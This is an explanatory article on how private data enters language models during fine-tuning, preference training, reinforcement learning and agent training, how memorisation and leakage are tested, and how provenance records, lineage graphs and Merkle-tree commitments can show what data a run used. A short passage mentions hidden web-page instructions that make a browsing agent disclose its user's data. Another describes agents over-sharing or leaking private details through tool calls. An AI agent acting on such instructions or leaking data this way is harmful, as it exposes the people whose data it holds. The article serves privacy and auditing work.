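# Tracking Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning Data, and Testing Whether Models Reveal It

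## How private data enters a model after pretraining, and how it can come out

Developers build large language models in two phases, pretraining and post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as feeding a model massive amounts of varied data so that it acquires broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the model to a purpose using smaller, selected datasets of worked examples, people's ratings of answers, tasks with checkable solutions, and records of software agents at work. Some of this data comes from inside an organisation and is about people who never expected a model to learn from it.

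Suppose a firm that services heat pumps fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, here the firm's old support tickets. In one ticket, a customer named Dana Reyes writes that her pump stops with error E7 after every power cut, and she asks for a call on her mobile number, which she includes. The engineer replies with a fix the firm has never published, which is to hold the reset button for ten seconds before restoring power. Months later, a stranger asks the model whom to call about error E7, and the answer contains Dana's number.

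The model may have learned the number from the ticket. The number could also have come from a document that the firm's software added to the model's prompt that day or from a public web page, or the model could have produced it by chance. Each of these causes requires a different fix.

### What each training stage consumes

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Write q for the prompt and y₁ … y_N for the tokens of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training lowers the quantity

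loss = − [ log π(y₁ | q) + log π(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log π(y_N | q, y₁ … y_N−1) ]

where π is the probability that the model gives to each next token. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, a benchmark for detecting post-training data, note that developers typically count only the answer's tokens in this sum and leave the prompt as context. In Dana's ticket her message is the prompt and the engineer's reply is the answer, so her number might seem safe as long as the engineer did not repeat it. It isn't. The model reads the prompt while it predicts the answer, so the prompt still influences how training changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, worked with German hospital reports and synthetic financial documents in which personal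 details stood only in the inputs. They still got the fine-tuned models to complete some of the names.

Preference training uses records that each contain a prompt, two answers and a verdict on which answer is better. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model itself so that the preferred answer becomes likelier relative to the rejected one. The model therefore trains on both answers, including a rejected one that quotes Dana's number. The other method first trains a separate reward model to predict the verdicts, and then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the main model writes its own answers and is adjusted according to their scores. Here the verdicts go into the reward model's weights, and the main model receives only prompts and scores. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, for example, the RL run takes only the prompts from preference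 data, and an existing open reward model scores the main model's answers. Private data can also be exposed to human raters before any training happens. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that contract workers who review chats to improve Meta's chatbots say they see users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers chose RLVR because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous automatic check. The data consists of tasks and checkers, with no written answers for the model to copy, and either can contain private details. If the heat-pump firm trains a model to turn tickets into structured records, the prompt contains the ticket and the checker contains the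 correct phone number to compare against the model's output.

Agent training brings in material that nobody selected. A rollout, one complete attempt at a task, includes the files the agent opened and the results its tools returned. The firm might pick a harmless task about an overdue invoice, and the agent's search of the ticket system might return Dana's ticket along with the invoice. Developers can also use agent runs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with all its training data. The models' fine-tuning data included about 22,600 runs on scientific literature and 6,600 on web search, all with real tools, plus 200,000 runs in which language models simulated the tools' responses.

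Other models produced those runs, so training on them is a case of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Distillation happens at several stages and makes it harder to say where a record came from. For example, the supervised dataset for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model contains 83,054 prompts that people wrote to a chatbot, taken from the public WildChat collection, with answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. If the heat-pump firm's support model writes ten thousand sample conversations to train a cheaper model, those conversations can include Dana's number even though they include none of the original tickets. How often this happens was still an open question in 2025. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, thought such inheritance likely but knew of no formal analysis of it.

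Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Zhang and colleagues ran the full sequence, using 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs, then 260,000 preference pairs, then 170,000 RL prompts. Teams that build reasoning models and agents often skip preference training, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide.

### Provenance, membership, memorisation and extraction

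Provenance is the ticket's history: Dana's web form, the support database, an export from which someone removed the surnames, the training file, and the run that used the file. This history is traced entirely through records, not through the model.

Membership means that a given dataset contained the ticket. Zhang and colleagues define it separately for each stage, which makes sense because the ticket could be in the reward model's training data and in no other dataset. Someone without access to the firm's files can only estimate membership from the model's behaviour, using a statistical test called membership inference.

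The model has memorised the ticket if its weights hold information specific to that ticket, beyond what general patterns explain. Xiong and colleagues describe a precise version of this definition, which they call counterfactual memorisation. It compares how two models treat a record, one trained with it and one without it. If only the model trained with the ticket can complete Dana's number, the ticket is the reason it can. Retraining a large model for every ticket would take far too much compute, so researchers train a few models and leave a subset of the data out of each.

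Extraction is the act of getting the record out. Szep and colleagues use a strict definition. Take the true text c that comes just before a private detail s of N tokens. The detail is extractable if

s = argmax f(s′ | c), over all s′ of N tokens,

that is, if the model rates the true detail as the likeliest of all continuations of that length. This test requires the original text, which the stranger asking about error E7 doesn't have. Xiong and colleagues therefore keep two terms apart. A string is "discoverable" if the model completes it from its true beginning, and "extractable", in their narrower sense, if someone could construct a working prompt without access to the training data.

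Both definitions so far are based on a single best answer, but deployed models usually choose their words partly at random. Another definition in the survey accounts for this by using the probability that the string appears at least once in n tries. If Dana's number has a one per cent chance of appearing in each answer, it has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a hundred answers (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

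A record can be in the training data without the model having memorised it, and the model can have memorised a record that no tester has yet found the prompt to extract. A correct private detail in the output doesn't prove memorisation either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sleeping Secrets* that wording and common patterns can be enough to reconstruct one. For example, anybody who knows a person's name and employer can often guess their work email address. In the hospital experiments, Szep and colleagues gave a small Llama model the text before each patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter. Before any fine-tuning on these private reports, the model completed 25 instances correctly. Afterwards it completed 91, all of which would have looked like leaks without the earlier figure. In both cases, the correct completions included only 15 different names.

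### Four routes out of the model

The stranger in the example received Dana's exact phone number. Word-for-word leaks are the easiest to recognise because a program can search for the string.

The model can also reveal the engineer's fix in different words. If a competitor's technician describes the fault, the model might suggest cutting the power, holding down the reset button for a while and then switching back on. Removing names and numbers from the tickets before training would not have prevented this, because the fix is the content of the ticket. This kind of leak is also harder to detect. Xiong and colleagues describe a common measure of approximate memorisation, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original and divides by length. It catches a lightly altered sentence, but an idea expressed in entirely new words can score as unrelated text.

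Confirmation is a third route, and it does not require the model to write anything private. Someone who already has all or most of the ticket measures the probability the model assigns to its text and concludes that the firm trained on it. For medical files, inclusion alone can be sensitive. One dataset in the hospital study, for example, consists of pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours. Dana herself may also want confirmation if she suspects that the firm used her ticket without asking.

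An agent can also leak data through its actions, for example by attaching the wrong file to an email, posting an internal document to a public page, or entering more information in a form than it requires. Its final message to the user may not mention the leak. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) lists public exposure of internal material and disclosure to the wrong recipient among the failures of such agents. *ToolMinimize* (2026) treats over-sharing in tool calls as the most pervasive threat, and adds that an agent delegating a subtask typically passes on the whole conversation, even if the subtask needs only a small part of it.

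*ToolMinimize* reasonably treats memorisation of training data as a separate problem, because an agent that over-shares is usually passing on something it has just read. But an agent can also leak memorised training data through its actions, for example by entering Dana's number from memory when a booking form requires a contact number. A test that checks only the model's chat replies will miss this.

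### Weights, prompt and storage

Any of these four routes counts as a leak of training data only if the information came from the model's weights. The same ticket could also be stored in two other places.

One source of leaked private data is the prompt, which is everything the model is given when it answers: the user's question, hidden instructions, documents that the software has looked up, and notes from earlier sessions. If a model repeats Dana's number because a search has just put her ticket into the prompt, the number did not come from training. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) covers this kind of leak under "information exfiltration", the unauthorised transfer of sensitive data from one context to another, and includes attacks in which hidden instructions on a web page make a browsing agent disclose its user's data. Controlling what the agent may read and where it may send data addresses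 this problem, but retraining the model would not.

Private data can also leak from the storage and software around a model, and such leaks are not evidence of what the model memorised. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes finding three open databases with about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, including chat transcripts and call recordings with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The databases had no password, so anyone with a web browser could read them without using the chatbot. In March 2023, a caching bug exposed some ChatGPT subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card numbers for nine hours. The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2024) reports the penalty that followed.

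A single product can hold private data in several of these places. Kim (2021) reported that the South Korean company Scatter Lab built a chatbot called Iruda, or Lee Luda, from messages that people had submitted to its dating-advice apps, and that the bot began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, which summarises the findings of the country's privacy regulator, Scatter Lab had trained its model on around 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It had separately loaded 100 million real messages into a response database, from which Iruda picked its replies. It had also posted models on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 messages, some of which contained names. An address in one of Iruda's replies could therefore be part of a stored message returned whole,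 so the replies alone are weak evidence of what the model's weights had memorised.

A developer can narrow down the source with two checks. If the number still appears when the same weights run without retrieved documents or tools, the prompt was not the source. If the model from before fine-tuning also produces the number, the tickets are not needed to explain it. Both checks need many repetitions because the model's output is sampled randomly.

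Outsiders can rarely run either check, and a private person's number in an answer may have come from somewhere other than private training data. In 2025 Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave out a man's number as a train company's helpline. *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (OECD, 2025) classes this as an incident of realised harm. Meta said, as quoted in *To avoid admitting ignorance*, that the number was on the man's business website and shared its first five digits with the real helpline. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. When two companies' systems give out the same wrong number, a shared public source seems more likely than one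 company's private training data, though the match doesn't prove it.

### What went in, and what comes out

Dana could put two questions to the firm: did her ticket go into the model, and will the model reveal it?

Only records can directly show what data a model was trained on after pretraining, and developers differ greatly in what they disclose. Ettinger and colleagues published the data for every stage of Olmo 3. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of the model's supervised stage, 660 billion tokens, and lists the broad kinds of data in it, including tool-calling traces, but doesn't describe individual datasets. Using private data can bring legal liability regardless of what the model later reveals. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each because it had used their conversations without clear, meaningful consent, an issue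 separate from what its chatbot later said to strangers, according to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*. The company has appealed.

The second question requires tests on the finished model, because even a complete list of the training data does not show which records the weights retained. The list is still needed, because the tests cannot establish what the training data contained. If the model fails to produce Dana's number, it may never have been trained on it, or it may have stored the number but not revealed it in response to the prompts that the testers tried. Li and colleagues stress that low recovery proves neither deletion nor intact storage. If the model does produce the number, it may have learned it from a public page or from another model's sample conversations, without her ticket ever entering its own training data.

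## Developers' records of which data entered a run

Suppose Dana Reyes, the customer in the heat-pump example, asks the firm whether it trained a model on her ticket. An engineer finds the training script, which loads a file called support-tickets-final. Colleagues have replaced that file twice since the run under the same name, and nobody knows which version the script loaded, so the firm can't answer her even though it kept the script.

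### What a usable record contains

A usable record identifies each item by its content instead of its file name. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the firm stores the hash of Dana's ticket, it can later check whether a file contains exactly that text, even if the file has moved. But once a script removes Dana's surname, the ticket has a new hash, and the firm can connect it to the old one only if it has stored a link between them.

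The record should also include the ticket's source, the terms under which Dana submitted it, and each step that filtered or rewrote it, with the version of the script used. Tickets that a filter removed should have an entry too. If a script dropped Dana's ticket for being too short, that entry is the firm's evidence that it never trained on the ticket.

A dataset version is then a fixed list of item hashes, and a manifest is a file listing exactly which data, code and settings went into one run. The manifest should include the sampling weights, meaning the share of training examples that the run drew from each dataset. If a run makes N draws, takes a share w of them from a dataset of n items, and picks evenly within it, then for each item

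expected appearances = N × w / n

If a run makes 100,000 draws and a dataset of 10,000 tickets has a 20 per cent share, the model trains on Dana's ticket about twice. At a share of 0.5 per cent, the model never trains on most of the tickets, even though the dataset is on the list. The share can also change during a run. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on adapting DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), sets out a schedule that raises operations-research data from 10 to 40 per cent of the mixture.

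Finally, the manifest identifies the checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights from the run. Developers can use a hash of the checkpoint file to match a deployed model to the run that produced it.

### A shared vocabulary and the tools in use

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for recording how data and models were produced. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a ticket, a dataset or a checkpoint. An activity, such as a filtering job or a training run, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity. Named relations connect them. For example, a training run "used" a dataset, and a checkpoint "wasGeneratedBy" the run and "wasDerivedFrom" the dataset. These statements form a lineage graph when drawn as linked nodes.

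An activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint, even though the activity used the paint and produced the painting. The standard doesn't specify when derivation holds, so whoever writes the record has to decide. This matters in model training because a run can load a dataset without ever sampling Dana's ticket from it.

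Common tools capture parts of this history. MLflow, an open-source program for logging experiments, stores a dataset's name, digest (a hash) and source, and optionally its column types and summary figures such as the number of rows. Because the digest covers the whole dataset, it can show that two runs used the same data, but it can't show whether that data included Dana's ticket unless the firm also kept the file. MLflow also lets users log only a dataset's metadata, which suits restricted data. It then computes the digest from the name, source and column types, so the contents could change without changing the digest. Databricks' *Log Inputs*, a reference page for this kind of logging, warns that the source may not exactly reproduce a dataset that someone transformed beforehand, which would include one with surnames removed.

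DVC, a data versioning tool, supplies what MLflow's digest leaves out. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that each DVC commit or tag identifies a fixed state of a dataset, which a training run can name as its input. The paper classes Weights & Biases with MLflow as an experiment tracker, a program that gathers a run's settings, dataset references and results into one record. A firm that uses DVC with a tracker can recover the exact training file and search it for Dana's ticket, if the run's record names the DVC version and nobody has deleted the stored data.

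Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) report in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that most frameworks write records in proprietary formats, which makes records from different tools hard to combine. One existing converter, MLflow2PROV, builds a PROV graph from MLflow's records and a project's code history, and their own library writes PROV files during training. They say few teams keep detailed logs because logging can slow a run down, takes work to set up and often brings no immediate benefit.

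### What reinforcement learning adds

Supervised fine-tuning data exists before the run starts, whereas in RL the model generates most of the training data during the run. *What Broke & Why* stresses that the newly updated model generates each next batch of rollouts. A list of an RL run's prompts therefore omits most of the text the model trained on.

For this reason, each rollout needs a label naming the checkpoint that generated it. The update also needs the probabilities that the model gave to its own words at the time, so the guide's code saves those too. An auditor could check the label by running the named checkpoint on the rollout and comparing its probabilities with the saved ones.

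The record also needs the version of the environment, the software in which the model acts. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) used training runs from four harnesses, the programs that pass files and commands between a model and a computer. On the selected RL tasks, the success rate was 6.9 per cent with the Aider harness and 27.0 per cent with OpenHands. A record that named the tasks but not the harness would omit a factor associated with a nearly fourfold difference in success.

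Such version labels can mislead. In *LocusRL* (2026), a study of models playing competitive games, the code read the environment's version from a setting and used a default value if nobody had set one. One model's records gave version A for training and version B, the default, for evaluation. The researchers couldn't tell from the labels whether the environment had changed, so they had to re-evaluate the same checkpoints in one common environment to separate the environment's effect from the models' behaviour. A hash of the program's own files, computed at startup, would be a safer label.

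If a reward model supplies the scores, the record should name its version and the preference data used to train it, since that data may contain material that the main model is never trained on. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) found 811 of the 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully, in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A team could keep TruthfulQA out of its RL prompts and still use a reward model trained on nearly all of the test's questions.

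Developers also discard many rollouts, or keep them without learning from them. A common method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights. But if two of the eight succeed, the six failures lower the mean and so change how strongly the model learns from the successes. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* reports the percentage of attempts with zero advantage, and keeps separate counts of processed records, complete rollouts and updates to the weights. Another reason to record discarded rollouts is that they often stay on disk, where another team may find them and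 train on them.

Simple checks can expose a faulty record. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), every run had to start without old checkpoints, and its number of rollouts had to roughly equal the number of steps times the batch size times the attempts per prompt. One run failed these checks because it had silently resumed an earlier, interrupted attempt, which left checkpoints from both in its files. The run would have passed a cruder check of whether the model had trained at all.

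### One conversation through a lineage graph

Suppose that Dana also chats with the firm's support assistant about error E7. The firm removes her name and number from the conversation and turns the rest into an RL task of proposing a repair for the symptoms. The checker looks for the unpublished reset-button fix. The firm trains model A on this task to produce model B. It then has a language model rewrite two successful rollouts as sample conversations, and uses those to fine-tune a cheaper model, C, which started out as a public model.

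| Activity | What it used | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Conversation 1, removal script | Copy 1 |
| Task writing | Copy 1 | Task 1 and its checker |
| RL run | Task 1, model A, environment | Rollouts 1 to 8, model B |
| Selection and rewriting | Rollouts 3 and 6, a rewriting model | Synthetic dataset 1 |
| Fine-tuning run | Synthetic dataset 1, a public model | Model C |

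To find every model descended from the conversation, a program starts with a set containing only conversation 1. It adds the products of every activity that used a member of the set, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. The first pass adds copy 1 and the second adds task 1. The third adds the eight rollouts and model B, the fourth adds the synthetic dataset, and the fifth adds model C. The program returns the models in the set, B and C. Model C never trained on the conversation, the copy or the task, and a search of its training file for Dana's name would find nothing.

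The answer lists the models that the conversation could have influenced. If all eight rollouts had failed, model B would still be on the list, even though the rewards for this task would have had no effect on its training. The list also doesn't show how much of the conversation reached model C. The two rewritten rollouts may contain the firm's unpublished fix, or only general advice about power supplies.

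Suppose that the firm, hoping to protect Dana's privacy, deleted the link between conversation 1 and copy 1. On its first pass, the program finds no activity that used conversation 1, so it stops and returns no models. It would return the same result for a conversation the firm had never used. A query starting from copy 1 would still return B and C, but nobody would know to start there. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal the link, because the copy's text differs from the original's.

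If the original still exists, the firm can search for copies with similar wording. This might work if few customers have reported error E7. If hundreds have, the search will find many candidates, and the firm will have no reliable way to choose between them. The firm should at least have marked the link as deleted, so that the program could return "unknown" instead of "none".

### Records made during the work: SLAI T-Rex

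The records in *SLAI T-Rex* have a marker of this kind. The project, at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, tracks five stages: further pretraining on operations-research documents, supervised fine-tuning, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment and evaluation. Each stage produces a manifest that lists the actual file paths, the main settings and the previous stage. One copy stays with the stage's output, so a colleague who copies a folder of converted weights also copies their history. Another copy goes into a central registry of plain text files.

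Every link in the chain has a confidence label. It is "exact_manifest" if the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest directly. It is "path_match" if the software inferred the link, for example because the fine-tuning run loaded its starting weights from the folder where the pretraining run had saved its own. It is "missing" if there was too little information to establish a link. A path match doesn't prove that the fine-tuning run used the pretraining run's weights, because the paths would still match if someone had overwritten the folder between the two runs. The last link, from deployment to evaluation, is optional. If the person running a test doesn't supply the deployment manifest, the software can't automatically tie the score to particular weights.

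These manifests describe runs and checkpoints. The project does not mention hashing individual training records, so someone could trace a deployed model back to a fine-tuning run but would then have to open the dataset itself. The project keeps more detailed records of the practice documents it generates, storing each one's generator, scenario, prompt version and check results. Fixed random seeds let engineers regenerate the underlying problem. The project did no RL training, so nobody has yet tried the design on a run that creates its own data.

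### Records recovered afterwards: OpenDataArena

The many groups that publish post-training datasets borrow from one another, and no common registry tracks the borrowing. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tries to reconstruct it from documentation. A language-model agent reads a dataset's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, and follows its links to papers, code and blogs. Other agents identify the datasets that went into it and exclude those mentioned only as tests or comparisons. For each proposed link between datasets, they record its type, a confidence rating and the passage that supports it. A further agent merges different names for the same dataset and discards unsupported links, and experts review the doubtful ones. The system then repeats the process for each source it finds. Starting from 70 datasets,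 it produced a graph of 411 datasets and 941 links.

Li, Shang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later started from 83 datasets and reached 430, with 971 links between them. They found that datasets often contain the same material twice. Exact duplicates make up 46.48 per cent of the open-instruct-v1 collection because it includes one of its sources both directly and through another dataset.

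Their findings on inheritance are more relevant to private data. The dataset Caco-1.3M does not explicitly include Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems used to test models, but it contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems, which arrived through two other datasets. Problems also passed from RL data to supervised data, by a path much like the one from Dana's conversation to model C. Skywork-OR1-RL-Data, a collection of RL tasks, contains 4,265 of the Omni-MATH problems, and SYNTHETIC-2-SFT-verified, a supervised dataset that drew on it, contains 1,014. The researchers could count these because the problems are public and the copies are exact. The count would miss rewritten problems, and an outsider couldn't run the same check for a private conversation.

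The language models used in this method can invent links between datasets. When a page says only that one dataset is "based on" another, the agents guess at the relationship or label it as direct inclusion. They also cannot find a source that a dataset's makers failed to report or chose to conceal. This gap is probably the most serious one for private data, because a company that trained on customers' chats without clear permission has good reason not to document it.

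Some of the aggregate figures should also be read with caution. *OpenDataArena* reports an average depth of 5.18 generations for mathematics datasets, while Li, Shang and colleagues report 2.92 for similar material. The earlier work also lists 435 upstream sources for one dataset, more than the 411 datasets in its whole graph, presumably because it counts a source once for every path that leads to it. The individual links, each with its supporting passage, are better evidence than these aggregates.

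### Whether anyone can reconstruct a lost history

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that nobody can reconstruct the provenance of a trained model after the fact. With ordinary software, a sceptic can often recompile the source code and check that the result matches the released program bit for bit. Retraining a model doesn't allow this check, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. Processors add numbers in varying order, rounding makes the order matter, and the differences build up over millions of steps. They conclude that the record made during training is "the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came to be".

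A rerun can't confirm a history, but if the firm still has its training file and a log of what the run sampled, it can look up Dana's ticket without repeating the run. *SLAI T-Rex* includes a tool that registers old runs from their surviving configuration files and checkpoints, and *OpenDataArena* recovered hundreds of links between datasets, some of them years old. Both rely on documents that somebody happened to keep, and neither can trace a single customer's ticket.

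The argument is stronger for RL. A rerun of supervised fine-tuning can at least use the same records, but in an RL rerun, a tiny numerical difference can change one word of a rollout, which changes the next update and every rollout after it. If the firm has deleted the original rollouts, rerunning the training will produce different ones.

Teams that kept a run's rollouts can also use them to reproduce its performance. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trained the original starting model to imitate the archived rollouts, with one update per batch in the original order. The new model's performance closely followed the original run's whole learning curve, but this doesn't recover the run's history. The researchers also reached the final performance without replaying the entire archive, so a good match can't prove that an archive is complete. One model's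 rollouts could also train another model, which gives developers a reason to keep such archives but means that any private text in them could be used to train later models.

When the records are missing, outside analysis may not show which data a model was trained on. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a released model that predicts how a walking robot will move. No released file lists the recordings used to train it. The researchers measured its error on eight recordings they had used to train their own models and on two they had held back. The errors were almost equal, at 0.083 and 0.085. Their own model's error was clearly higher on the two held-back recordings (0.12, against 0.075 on the other eight). The released model might have been trained on all ten recordings or on none of them, so the researchers decided not to describe any test of it as using unseen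 data.

Missing links between datasets and models can also prevent action on a known problem. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Its report recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody could automatically generate a list of those models because no software connected the dataset to the models descended from it.

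### Keeping records and deleting personal data

The firm needs the link between Dana's conversation and copy 1 to find out where her words went. The link is personal data, because it shows whose words the copy contains. While it exists, the copy is anonymous only to people who can't see the link, and European data protection law would generally require the firm to keep treating the copy as personal data. Deleting the link protects Dana from a curious employee or a thief, but if she later asks the firm to delete everything derived from her conversation, the firm can't find it.

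*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven states that information passes through in an AI system, including collected, transformed, generated and acted upon. It says that each change of state alters the questions about provenance, legal basis and retention. The firm therefore has to decide separately how long to keep the conversation, the copy, the task, the rollouts and the synthetic dataset. If it deletes only the conversation and the copy, any rollouts that quote them will remain.

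The firm can ease the conflict if Dana asks for deletion while the link still exists. It can run the lineage query first, then delete every item the query finds in its datasets. It can keep a short entry with a random case number, the date and the names of the affected models, B and C. The entry contains none of her words, and the firm can use it to identify the models that still need attention, since deleting files doesn't change the models' weights. This doesn't help people whose links the firm has already destroyed.

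The firm could instead delete the text and keep only its hash, which would let it recognise the ticket if someone tried to add it to a dataset again. But a hash protects short texts badly. An ordinary computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers within hours and find the one that matches. Anyone who already has the full text of Dana's ticket can also hash it and learn whether the firm's list includes it. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret value into the calculation, stops outsiders from doing either. The firm can later destroy the key so that it can no longer check for matches itself. Each rewritten version of the ticket still needs its own hash and link.

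The firm could instead make the link less precise, for example by recording that a batch of 1,000 conversations became copies 1 to 1,000 but not which conversation became which copy. A query about Dana would return every model descended from the batch, possibly including some that were never trained on her words. If she asked for deletion, the firm would have to delete all 1,000 copies or leave hers in place.

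Any scheme that allows deletion also lets a dishonest developer remove inconvenient entries. Later changes become detectable if the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the contents of a record, but deleting Dana's ticket at her request would then also be detected as a change. If the firm commits to keyed hashes instead of the text, it can erase her ticket and the key without changing the commitment. It could then no longer prove to anyone, including Dana, what the erased entry had contained.

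## Proofs and disclosures that outsiders can check

If the heat-pump firm tells Dana that its records contain no trace of her ticket, she can't check the claim. The firm could have edited the records after she asked, or trained on a file it never listed. A developer can rule out later edits by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the dataset before training. Ruling out unlisted files is much harder, because someone has to prove that the model was trained on the committed dataset and nothing else.

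### Committing to a dataset

Developers usually compute a commitment to a dataset with a Merkle tree. If the dataset has eight tickets, with Dana's third, the firm hashes each one to get h₁ to h₈. It then hashes these values in pairs to get four new values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the two together to get a single root. It publishes the root or deposits it with a regulator.

To prove that Dana's ticket is in the dataset, the firm sends her three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. She hashes her own copy of the ticket to get h₃ and computes

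h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If Dana's result equals the published root, her ticket was in the committed dataset, because nobody can feasibly find a different set of inputs that leads to the same root. Each level of the tree halves the number of values, so a proof for one record in a dataset of n needs about log₂ n hashes, or about twenty for a million records. Dana can't read the other tickets from the hashes, though the firm should add a random value to each ticket before hashing it so that she can't confirm guesses about short texts.

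Dana would probably prefer proof that her ticket is absent. An inclusion proof covers only one position, so with the tree as described, the firm would have to open every position to show that none holds her ticket. The usual solution is to sort the tickets by hash. Suppose the hash of Dana's ticket begins with 5c, and the firm proves that the third position holds a hash beginning with 4a and the fourth a hash beginning with 71. Her ticket would have to be between them, but there is no position there, so it is absent. This only works if the whole tree is sorted, so somebody has to check the order, or the firm has to use a type of tree in which the hash determines the position.

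Even a valid proof of absence covers only one exact text, because an edited or reworded copy has a different hash. The firm could prove that Dana's original ticket is absent from a dataset that still contains her phone number and the unpublished fix.

Some designs let auditors ask broader questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function over them, with a proof that the result is correct. An auditor could ask whether any record contains Dana's number. This check would find a reworded ticket that kept the number, but not one that kept only the fix. A Delft thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, proposes a protocol for measuring the overlap between a trainer's dataset and a data owner's private records without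 showing the auditor either one. The protocol covers linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models.

None of this yet involves a model. The firm could commit to ten thousand harmless tickets and train on ten thousand others.

### Saving checkpoints and re-running parts of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) was an early attempt to connect a dataset to a model. Its protocol repeats only small parts of the training run, because an auditor who repeated every developer's whole run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

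Before training, the developer hashes every record and combines the hashes into a random seed. The seed sets the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one record gives a completely different order, which stops the developer from later inventing a second dataset that would have led to the same model. During training the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and afterwards it gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.

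The auditor starts with a cheap test. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so for a record d and a checkpoint W the auditor computes

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the record or made up the checkpoint. Testing one per cent of the data adds about 1.3 per cent to the cost of the original training.

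The auditor then picks suspicious stretches of the run and repeats the training for them. Repeating the same training gives slightly different results because of hardware noise, so the auditor has to allow some difference between the new checkpoint and the claimed one. In cleverhans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), which explains an earlier version of the technique, the allowance is about a hundredth of the average difference between two independently trained models.

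Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. In one experiment they secretly added data to one of the training run's 18 segments, either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more computer code. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, because an auditor can't test for text they don't know exists. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition. A developer could hide the unusual movement by replacing some declared records with undeclared ones. The researchers' separate test for missing records distinguished a segment trained on all its declared data from one trained without 5 per cent of it.

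A single ticket is far below these amounts. The researchers write that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a difference of a few records, and that theirs can't yet detect copyright violations. Their check also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash data that the model hasn't generated yet. And the auditor has to see the private data and the weights, so Dana would need to trust the auditor.

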